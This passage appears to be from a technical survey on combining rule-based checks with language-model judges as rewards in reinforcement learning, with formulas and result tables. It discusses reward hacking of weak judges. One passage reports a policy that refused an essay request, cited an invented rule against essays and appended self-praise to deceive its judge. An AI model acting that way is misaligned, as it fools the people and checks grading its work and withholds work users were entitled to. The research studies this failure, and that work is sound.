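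For checking final answers in mathematics, requiring both the rule and the judge to accept an answer usually loses more in recall than it gains in precision. Math-Verify already has a precision of 99.5% on DeepScaleR, so there are hardly any false positives to remove. By the estimate above, adding the small R1-Distill judge in this way would cut recall from 93.5% to about 74%.

Requiring agreement makes more sense where the checking program is too lenient. This often happens with code, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, accept 15.3% of a base model's samples that a larger set of tests rejects. On inspection, however, only about half of these samples proved to be wrong.

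Suppose a set of tests accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, and 100 of 1,000 programs are correct. The tests pass 95 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, a precision of 51%. If a judge then accepts 90% of the correct programs that passed and 20% of the wrong ones, about 86 correct and 18 wrong programs earn reward. Precision rises to 83%, while recall falls from 95% to about 86%. The benefit would be smaller if the judge tended to accept the same wrong programs as the tests, since $q$ would then be higher.

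### Rules for format, a judge for correctness

The two graders can also check different things. *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tencent system that trains a model to decide when a mathematics problem needs long reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter language model compares each output with the reference answer step by step, considering the question's type and whether it has several parts. For outputs with long reasoning, rules check only that the required markers are present and that the layout follows the standard. Wang and colleagues chose a judge for correctness because they found it more accurate than rules on complex formulas and unusual formatting.

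In this design, the judge alone decides whether an answer is correct. It has to run on every answer, even the easy ones that a rule would have accepted immediately, and the system's recall and false positive rate are those of the judge. In the study by Huang and colleagues, judges of similar size had a recall of 93% to 95% on DeepScaleR when used alone, about the same as Math-Verify. Adding Math-Verify raised this to 97%. Wang and colleagues used a different judge and different questions, but these results suggest that leaving correctness entirely to the judge gives up some recall when a good rule-based check is available.

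The judge's verdicts also influence the reward in a less direct way. The policy writes half of its answers to each question with long reasoning and half with short reasoning, and then earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ +1.5 & \text{if it is correct and in the preferred style} \\ +1 & \text{if it is correct and in the other style} \end{cases}$$

The reward favors short reasoning when the share of short answers that the judge accepts exceeds a threshold, and long reasoning otherwise. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, each question gets 16 answers, 8 of them short. Suppose the threshold is 50% and 4 of the 8 short answers are correct. If the judge accepts only those 4, the question counts as difficult, and correct long answers earn the higher reward. If the judge mistakenly accepts a fifth, the question counts as easy, and this one error moves the bonus from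 every correct long answer to every short answer that the judge accepted. The full reward also penalizes very long outputs and introduces the bonus gradually, but it still depends on the judge's verdicts in this way.

Wan and colleagues left out a format reward because their base model already followed the required format well enough. They also thought that rewarding format too heavily could make the task too simple and lead the policy to explore fewer ways of reasoning.

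### Estimating the rule's error rate

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model to estimate how often the rule rejects correct answers, rather than to grade each answer, and then adjusts the training update to compensate. The paper calls rechecking a rejected answer an "appeal". According to Gupta and Joshi, the system sends only about 10% of the rule's rejections to the small model. In the example with 600 correct answers, it would recheck about 47 answers instead of 472.

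The correction starts from a model of how errors distort the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, who developed a related method, write the average reward for a question as

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the false positive and false negative rates. With a perfect grader, a correct answer earns 1 more than a wrong one on average. With errors, the difference shrinks to $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. In the worked example, the difference is 0.88 for the rule alone and 0.90 with the fallback judge, so by this measure the judge barely helps. If it accepted more than 6% of wrong answers, it would make the difference smaller than it was without a judge.

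If both error rates are known, one can reverse the distortion. Cai and colleagues' "backward" correction replaces each reward with an estimate that is right on average:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

If a rule rejects 12% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1/0.88, or about 1.14, and a rejected one gets 0. A correct answer then earns 1 on average, as it should, because the rule accepts 88% of correct answers. When the error rates are high, the denominator is close to zero, and the corrected rewards become large and erratic.

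GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, which cancels any constant factor, so multiplying every reward by 1.14 has no effect. Gupta and Joshi explain that this is why Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. both apply their corrections after the normalization.

Cai and colleagues' "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate, $\rho^-$. It weights each answer's contribution to the policy update so that the average update points in the right direction. Accepted answers get a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones get $-(1-\rho^-)$. With $\rho^- = 0.12$, these weights are +0.12 and −0.88. A correct answer is accepted with probability 0.88 and rejected with probability 0.12, so its average weight is zero. A wrong answer's average weight is negative, equal to $-(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$, and the false positive rate, $\rho^+$, affects only its size. On average, the update therefore lowers the probability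 of wrong answers, which raises the probability of correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where false rejections depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gain over a purely rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code by correcting for the errors of existing reward models. They compared each reward model with and without the correction, so their figures do not show an advantage over a rule.

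Since the judge only supplies an estimate, no answer earns reward just because the judge accepted it. This should make the judge much harder to exploit, but a biased judge can still distort the estimate. One simple estimate of the rule's false negative rate is the number of answers that the rule rejects and the judge accepts, divided by the number that either accepts. With the judge from the worked example, this gives about 9% in the easy case and 32% in the hard one, although the true rate is 12% in both. The judge's false positives inflate the estimate when most of the answers the rule rejects are wrong.

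The correction also assumes that errors are random among correct answers and among wrong ones. El Mansouri and colleagues let the error rates vary from question to question, but not between two correct answers to the same question. Xin points out that the corrections take error rates as inputs, while actual errors follow patterns. If a rule always rejects 45° and always accepts π/4, correcting for its average error rate still gives 45° the negative weight every time. A fallback judge that recognises the two as equivalent would reward 45°.

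Wrong reference answers are a harder case. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested existing improvements to the training algorithm with half of the reference answers wrong. None beat ordinary GRPO on the same data by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. Gupta and Joshi add that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and that only rechecking the reference answers worked. A judge that only compares answers with the reference cannot help either, because it relies on the same wrong reference as the rule.

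## What changes when the judge gives graded scores or has no reference answer?

With graded scores, the policy can learn which of eight wrong answers came closest to being right. But if the reward is the sum of the judge's score and the result of the rule-based check, a wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a correct one. Without a reference answer, the judge has nothing to compare the policy's answer with, and policies have repeatedly learned to get high scores from such judges with poor answers.

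### Adding a score to a verdict

The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

$$r = w\,r_{\text{rule}} + (1-w)\,s$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight of the rule's verdict. If $w$ is 0.3, a correct answer with one terse line of working gets 1 from the rule and 0.3 from the judge, for a reward of 0.51. A wrong answer with a long, confident derivation gets 0 from the rule and 0.95 from the judge, for a reward of about 0.67. The wrong answer earns the higher reward whenever its judge score exceeds the correct answer's by more than $w/(1-w)$, which is 0.43 here.

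Judges do make this kind of mistake. In a case from *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (2026), a customer asks whether a database will be migrated but does not say which one. The judge gave 0.60 to the right reply, which asks for the database's ID, and 0.82 to a polished explanation that answered too early. If a rule had accepted only the right reply, a weighted sum would still have ranked the wrong one first for any $w$ below 0.18.

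Giving the rule more than half the weight keeps every correct answer ranked above every wrong one, because two judge scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. But it doesn't limit the judge's influence when the rule gives every answer in a group the same score. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, and the judge gives one of them 0.9 and the others 0.5. Because GRPO normalizes rewards within the group, the favored answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get, whether the judge's weight is 0.5 or 0.01. This helps training if the favored answer is the closest to correct, but harms it if that answer is only the best written.

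The problem grows as developers add more terms to the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training agents, describes a reward that combined a score for correctness with four scores for good behavior, such as low cost and little redundancy. The behavior scores were easier to earn, so the policy could use them to make up for lost correctness.

If the reward multiplies its terms instead of adding them, a zero from either grader makes the whole reward zero. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a verifier's score by that of a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's outputs from human demonstrations. On bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well. On a coding puzzle where the policy could easily cheat the verifier, multiplying did much better. The discriminator gave the cheating outputs a score of zero, which made the product zero,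 whereas a sum still rewarded them for passing the verifier.

A program can hold the veto too. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains agents for educational software, uses the reward

$$R = (1-C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J)$$

where $C$ is 1 if a program detects a critical violation and 0 otherwise, $T$ and $P$ are the program's graded checks of what the agent did and in what order, and $J$ is the judge's score. A violation sets the reward to zero, however good the text is, and saves a call to the judge. The terms inside the brackets can still trade off against each other. An agent with $T = P = 0.6$ and a perfect score from the judge earns 0.72, slightly more than the 0.69 for one with $T = P = 0.9$ and a judge's score of 0.2.

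### HERO: graded scores inside the rule's verdict

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents HERO, a method developed for mathematics in which a score can never overturn the rule-based check. The scorer is AceMath-RM-7B, a trained reward model that rates a solution without access to the reference answer. When this model was the only reward on hard-to-check questions, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100.

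HERO first splits each group of answers into those the rule accepted and those it rejected. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the rule rejected the answer} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the rule accepted it} \end{cases}$$

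The minimum and maximum come from the answer's own set, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Rejected answers score between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, every accepted answer scores higher than every rejected one. Tao and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 for easy-to-check questions and 0.1 otherwise. The table compares HERO with an equal-weight sum for five invented answers, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$.

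| Answer | Rule | Raw score | Equal-weight sum | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | 2 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| B | accepts | 6 | 3.5 | 1.05 |
| C | rejects | 9 | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| D | rejects | 5 | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| E | rejects | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The sum ranks C, a wrong answer, first. HERO puts it below both correct answers.

HERO then gives more weight to questions on which the raw scores vary more, since Tao and colleagues expect the policy to learn more from them. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's raw scores and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average over training, the weight is

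$$w(\sigma) = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

With the main text's default values (a range of 0.5 to 2 and $k = 5$), a question with average spread gets a weight of 1.25, and one with half a point more spread gets 1.89. The appendix lists a wider range, 0.4 to 3, with $k = 6$. The published formula multiplies each reward by this weight, but standard GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, which would cancel a factor shared by the whole group. The weight can only have an effect if it is applied after normalization, as the step's name, "variance-aware advantage reweighting", suggests.

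Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 questions. Each cell below gives the average score on four tests with easy-to-check answers, then the average on two tests with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded.

| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check questions | Trained on hard-to-check questions | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 55.1 / 54.0 |
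| Rule alone | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.1 / 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge | 58.1 / 62.5 | 55.6 / 54.5 | 58.0 / 63.3 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO scored highest in every column, but its lead over the off-the-shelf judge was only 0.8 to 3.9 points. With a weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B, and easy-to-check training questions, it beat the rule by 2.5 points on the easy-to-check tests and 2.3 on the other tests. On one of those other tests, HardVerify-Math, it scored 28.4, below the rule's 31.6.

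Blending the two rewards in a simple weighted sum did much worse than HERO. With 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight on the rule, it scored 55.9 to 58.7 on the easy-to-check tests, about the same as the rule alone. On hard-to-check questions it scored 60.2 to 61.4, against 73.2 for HERO. That 73.2 is HERO's score on HardVerify-Math only, where the rule alone scored 61.0, so blending seems to have added nothing there either.

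Removing the weighting by spread lowered HERO's scores from 62.0 to 60.8 and, on HardVerify-Math, from 73.2 to 69.4. The second drop could be chance, because the standard error is about 3 points with one sampled answer to each of the benchmark's 250 questions. Most of the benefit seems to come from spreading out the rewards of rejected answers. Training that spread out only those rewards, and gave accepted answers a fixed reward, reached 61.4 and 68.4.

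HERO recovers few of the rule's false negatives. In the trigonometry example with eight answers, suppose the reward model scores 45° highest of the six rejected answers and gives the five wrong ones the same low score. HERO then gives 45° an advantage of about −0.39, compared with −0.58 under the rule alone and +1.29 under a fallback judge that accepts it. The policy still learns to avoid 45°, but slightly less strongly than under the rule alone. A wrongly rejected answer gets a clearly positive advantage only when the rule has rejected the whole group. HERO's best results came from training on easy-to-check questions, where the rule makes few mistakes, so its gains probably come mainly from groups where the rule gives every answer the same verdict.

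### What would carry over to a frozen judge

The separate rescaling needs only one number per answer, which a frozen judge could supply. A yes-or-no judge would divide each set into two levels, and one that gives whole numbers would produce many ties. A common fix is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. The weighting by spread also applies, but $k$ depends on the units of the score and would need retuning. The weighting would also work poorly with a judge that gives nearly everything the same mark, which Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists among the known biases of language model judges.

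The reward model's skill at ranking mathematical solutions might not carry over to a frozen judge. Tao and colleagues checked whether the reward model scored accepted answers above rejected ones in the same group. It ranked 92% of such pairs correctly in the median group, but did little better than chance in about one group in seven. HERO also depends on how the model ranks accepted answers against each other and rejected answers against each other, which this test does not measure. Tao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only as a standalone judge, never as HERO's scorer, so their results don't show how well a frozen judge would do in that role.

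A frozen scorer might be safer where the rule gives no useful signal. *VeriGate* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses a scorer for individual reasoning steps only when every answer in a group has failed the verifier's check. The paper reports that this worked better than mixing the verifier's verdict into the step scores on every question, and that it avoided the reward hacking seen when the step scorer supplied the whole reward.

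### Instructions that code can only partly check

Many tasks have no reference answer but have parts that a program can check. A user might ask for a product description that is under 100 words, includes the word "waterproof", and has a playful tone. Code can count the words and find the keyword, but it cannot judge the tone.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 instructions for *VerIF*, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. About 78% of the constraints need judgment. Code checks length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model with no extra training for this task, checks the rest in one pass. Each grader returns 1 only if the response meets every constraint that grader checks, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

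This equal-weight sum is less risky here than in mathematics because the two graders check different requirements. A response that meets only the tone requirement or only the length requirement scores 0.5. Multiplying the verdicts would give it zero, and the policy would learn nothing from a group in which every response broke the word limit. However, with a sum, the policy can learn to meet only the easier requirement.

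Before training any policy, Peng and colleagues tested the graders on pairs of responses, one of which followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke only a constraint that code can check, code picked the better one 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke only a constraint that needs judgment, the figures were 13.2% for code and 48.1% for QwQ-32B. The low figures are probably due to ties, where a grader passes or fails both responses. Used together, the two graders picked the better response in 58.1% of all pairs.

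They then trained Tülu 3's supervised model with several versions of the reward.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B, only for constraints that need judgment | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code, only for checkable constraints | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
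| Code and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

The full combination also beat the finished Tülu 3 model, which scored 79.7 on IFEval. Leaving out the judge lowered scores the most and left the policy worse on CFBench than before training. Using a 72-billion-parameter model that does not reason at length as the judge gave clearly worse results than using QwQ-32B on two of the three tests. Peng and colleagues suggest that checking several constraints in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning.

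Checking with code helped less than the test on pairs would suggest. Having QwQ-32B check everything instead lowered results by only 2 to 3 points, even though it was much worse than code at checking length and keywords. However, QwQ-32B's rewards rose faster during training, which Peng and colleagues think may mean that it was easier for the policy to exploit.

### Judges with only a list of criteria

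For a medical question with no single right answer, developers often give the judge a list of criteria, called a rubric, written for that question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that it credited:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge credits it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this kind of linear sum as the default. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also tests an alternative in which the judge sees all the criteria and gives a single overall score, so that nobody has to tune the weights.

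Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models served as a reference panel. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria on medical answers from the untrained policy, and the strong judge wrongly credited 4.8%.

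Those figures understate what happened in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

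The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied the required point without stating it, or when it covered the right topic without making the specific claim. Each kind accounted for about a third of the mistakes.

Policies exploit such a weakness sooner when it is easier to find. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by planting known biases in a judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

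### When the stronger judge is fooled too

One natural remedy to try is a judge that reasons before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with judges that scored each response from 0 to 9 without a reference answer. Most were Qwen3 models that the researchers had fine-tuned to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, so they were not frozen in the sense used here. The larger model also graded the trained policies.

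Policies learned to exploit judges that scored without reasoning, at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They earned nearly the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge criteria written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policy still exploited the judge.

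Policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but one the researchers inspected closely had learned to deceive it. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on personal habits, this Llama-3.1-8B policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, marked the response as finished, and then added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers read more than 100 of its outputs and consistently found this pattern. The judge's prompt already warned against such tricks, and rewriting it did not help. The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1 as the judge on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5.

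The closest test of a frozen judge used Qwen3-4B with reasoning but no fine-tuning. Its scores for the policies rose quickly, while those from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement. When there is a reference answer and a reliable rule, a refusal would fail the check. An open-ended essay has no such check, and even a word-count rule might pass a refusal that includes self-praise, because the self-praise counts as words.

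### Judge errors and badly written criteria

A criterion can also reward the wrong thing when the judge applies it correctly. If a criterion asks only for "a dose" of a drug and an answer gives a dangerous dose, the judge is right to credit it, and someone has to rewrite the criterion. If the criterion requires both the dose and a warning about liver damage, and the judge credits an answer that gives only the dose, the judge has made an error that a better judge would probably catch.

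To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare responses with and without the criteria. With the criteria, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions, but without them it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

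The criteria may explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being accurate or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Trained on these criteria, the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Still, language model judges tend to favor long answers, so judge bias is unlikely to explain the panel's preference for the shorter originals.

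*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. This makes the criteria harder to exploit but cannot add missing ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training. Showing a reference answer to whoever writes the criteria also helps, even if the judge never sees it. Gupta and Joshi cite a HealthBench score of 35.9 for a policy trained on criteria written with a reference answer, against 32.0 for criteria written without one.

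## Which models serve as judges, and what are they asked?

Frozen judges range from general-purpose models with 1.5 billion parameters to ones with 120 billion. When a reference answer exists, nearly all of them only decide whether the policy's answer is equivalent to it. Developers differ more over what to show the judge and whether it should reason before giving a verdict.

### The prompt

Wan and colleagues give their judge two answers labeled only "Answer 1" and "Answer 2". Answer 1 is always the policy's and Answer 2 is always the reference, but the judge is not told this, so it compares the two without treating either as the reference. It explains its decision and then writes YES or NO in double square brackets.

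Huang and colleagues wrote two prompts. The short one, for general-purpose judges, gives the judge only the reference answer and the policy's extracted answer. The judge returns a boxed 1 if the two are mathematically equivalent, and a boxed 0 if they are not or if the policy's answer is nonsense, such as a random string. The long prompt, for trained verifiers, adds the question and asks the verifier to review the question and reference, compare the answers, explain the comparison, and then give a boxed verdict.

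Comparing an answer with a reference is usually much easier than solving the problem. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters would get many competition problems wrong, and if it relied on its own solution over the reference, it would reject correct answers. To prevent this, the labelling prompt in *Libra* (2025) calls the reference authoritative and judges correctness by agreement with it. Tasks with several good answers need a looser instruction. *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for visual reasoning, tells the judge to accept any valid variation of the reference, but to treat the reference as correct about what an image shows.

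Including the question gives the judge context it may need. For instance, if the reference answer is 600/7, whether 85.71 is acceptable depends on whether the question asked for an exact value. But the judge may also try to solve the question, so Huang and colleagues left it out of the short prompt to reduce overthinking.

Most judges see only the policy's final answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* withholds the policy's reasoning because it could bias the judge. Reasoning can also run to thousands of words, which take time to process and add more text that could sway the verdict. But a judge that sees only the extracted answer cannot correct an extraction error, so if a program picks out the wrong part of a response, the rule and the fallback judge will both reject a correct answer. *Libra* avoids this by giving the judge the whole response and having it find the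 final answer itself.

The *Vero* prompt also penalizes attempts to persuade the judge. An answer automatically scores 1 if it contains a note to the judge or commentary on how the policy constructed it. Such a warning is worth including but is weak protection, since a policy in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned to fool a judge that had a similar one.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far, so an explanation can change the verdict only if it comes first. A bare YES or NO, as in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, takes less compute and is easy to turn into a graded score. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* tests a version of the reward that uses the probability of the judge's first output token, which would mean little if the judge began with an explanation.

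Boxes and double brackets rarely occur in ordinary prose, so a training program that looks for the verdict inside them is unlikely to mistake a "no" in the explanation for the judge's decision. Developers also need a default for when a judge runs out of space before reaching a verdict, and rejecting the answer is the cautious choice.

Judges that do not reason at length usually run at temperature zero. For judges with some randomness, taking the majority of several verdicts can reduce its effect. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* tried this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct but chose a single verdict, which saved computation without making the grading worse.

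Judges can also be inconsistent across comparisons. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to compare pairs of answers to the same problem. The model sometimes judged that answer A matched B and B matched C, but that A did not match C. A rule that converts every answer to one standard form cannot produce this inconsistency.

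### Accuracy on the answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested judges on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that Math-Verify had not accepted, which are the kind a fallback judge would see. The table averages the results over four mathematics datasets.

| Judge | Kind | Parameters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | General | 1.5B | 0.66 | 0.54 |
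| Qwen2.5-Math | Mathematics | 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| R1-Distill | Reasoning | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 | General | 7B | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Mathematics | 7B | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| R1-Distill | Reasoning | 7B | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | Trained verifier | 0.5B | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | Trained verifier | 1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| general-verifier | Trained verifier | 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
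| xVerify-3B-Ia | Trained verifier | 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The six frozen judges accept only 49% to 59% of the correct answers that the rule rejected, so a fallback judge of this size fails to recover nearly half of the rule's false negatives. The judges still do far better than chance. At least two thirds of the answers they accepted were correct, while the precision of random guessing suggests that only about 17% of all the rejected answers were correct.

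Increasing a judge's size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters mostly makes it accept fewer wrong answers. Precision rises by 11 to 18 points, while recall hardly changes except for the reasoning model. If 17% of the answers are correct, the general Qwen2.5 judge accepts roughly 6% of wrong answers at the smaller size and 2% at the larger one. This greatly improves the reward on hard questions, where most answers that reach the judge are wrong.

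Extra training in mathematics made little difference. The general and mathematical models perform almost identically at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the mathematical model has four points higher recall and four points lower precision.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The small R1-Distill judge, which Huang and colleagues chose for their training runs, has a precision of 75% and a recall of 61% on ORZ-Math. On Skywork-OR1, the figures are 52% and 33%, so almost half of the answers it accepts there are wrong.

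These are also the hardest answers to judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested six judges, some of them trained verifiers, on a policy's answers to problems with whole-number answers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, with the small R1-Distill judge lowest. Even a weak judge can score well on such a test, but a rule would already grade most of those answers correctly.

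### When reasoning helps

Some equivalences take several steps to establish. To match n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 with a binomial coefficient, a judge has to recall the formula, expand it and simplify. A model that reasons at length can write out each step and use it in the next, while one that answers immediately has to complete every step before its first word. This probably explains why the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill judge recovers more correct answers than the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size, 59% against 51%. However, R1-Distill's precision is five points lower.

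When two answers plainly match, extra reasoning steps only add chances for error. If a judge makes an error in 2% of its steps and never corrects one, a ten-step chain fails about 18% of the time. This overthinking is mainly a problem for small reasoning models. Without a rule-based check, the small R1-Distill judge accepts only 72% to 78% of correct answers, depending on the dataset. The 7-billion-parameter version accepts 88% to 94%, about the same as the general Qwen2.5 judge of that size.

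Training can improve a judge's performance. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small R1-Distill model to give shorter, more focused judgments, and its recall on all DeepScaleR answers rose from 77% to 89%. Lyu and colleagues found a similar improvement on whole-number answers, from 0.933 to 0.979.

### Trained verifiers

In Huang and colleagues' results, trained verifiers perform much better than frozen judges of similar size. The best is general-verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, its developers started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the Qwen2.5-Math judge in the table is a closely related model without the specialised training. General-verifier's precision is 23 points higher than that judge's, and its recall is 32 points higher.

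The two xVerify models show that a verifier does not need to write out its reasoning. Both output a verdict directly, yet the 0.5-billion-parameter version does at least as well as the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge on both measures.

Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which included the question for the trained verifiers but not for the frozen judges. The gap shrinks once the rule has accepted the easy answers. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify has a recall of 98.7% with general-verifier as the fallback and 96.8% with the small R1-Distill judge. On Skywork-OR1, the figures are 97.6% and 90.3%. These tests contain only real attempts at an answer, so they don't measure how a verifier handles content-free answers such as a lone symbol.

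Newer general-purpose models can match or beat trained verifiers. Aggarwal and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested both on problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had people label each answer as correct or wrong. Their published percentages imply 75 correct answers and 93 wrong ones. The table converts their results from percentages to counts.

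| Grader | Kind | Correct answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rule | 5 | 88 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | Trained verifier | 69 | 14 |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | Trained verifier | 60 | 4 |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | Trained verifier | 65 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | General-purpose | 70 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | General-purpose | 71 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 69 | 2 |
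| o3 | General-purpose | 70 | 5 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model is the better choice for these problems, and attribute the trained verifiers' lower accuracy mainly to low recall. That explanation fits CompassVerifier but not general-verifier, which accepts nearly as many correct answers as o3 does and loses accuracy by accepting wrong ones.

The results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because the general-purpose models here are newer and mostly larger. The answers are also more complex than those in common training datasets, which may put a specialised verifier at a disadvantage. With only 168 cases, gaps of two or three answers mean little.

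Math-Verify's results look poor partly because the set contains only cases where it disagreed with a strong judge. Even so, its 88 wrong acceptances are surprising, because it is nearly always right when it accepts an answer to an ordinary mathematics problem. Those 88 answers would never reach a fallback judge. For matrices and piecewise functions, it may be safer to have the judge grade every answer, as Aggarwal and colleagues did when they trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

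### How large the judge needs to be

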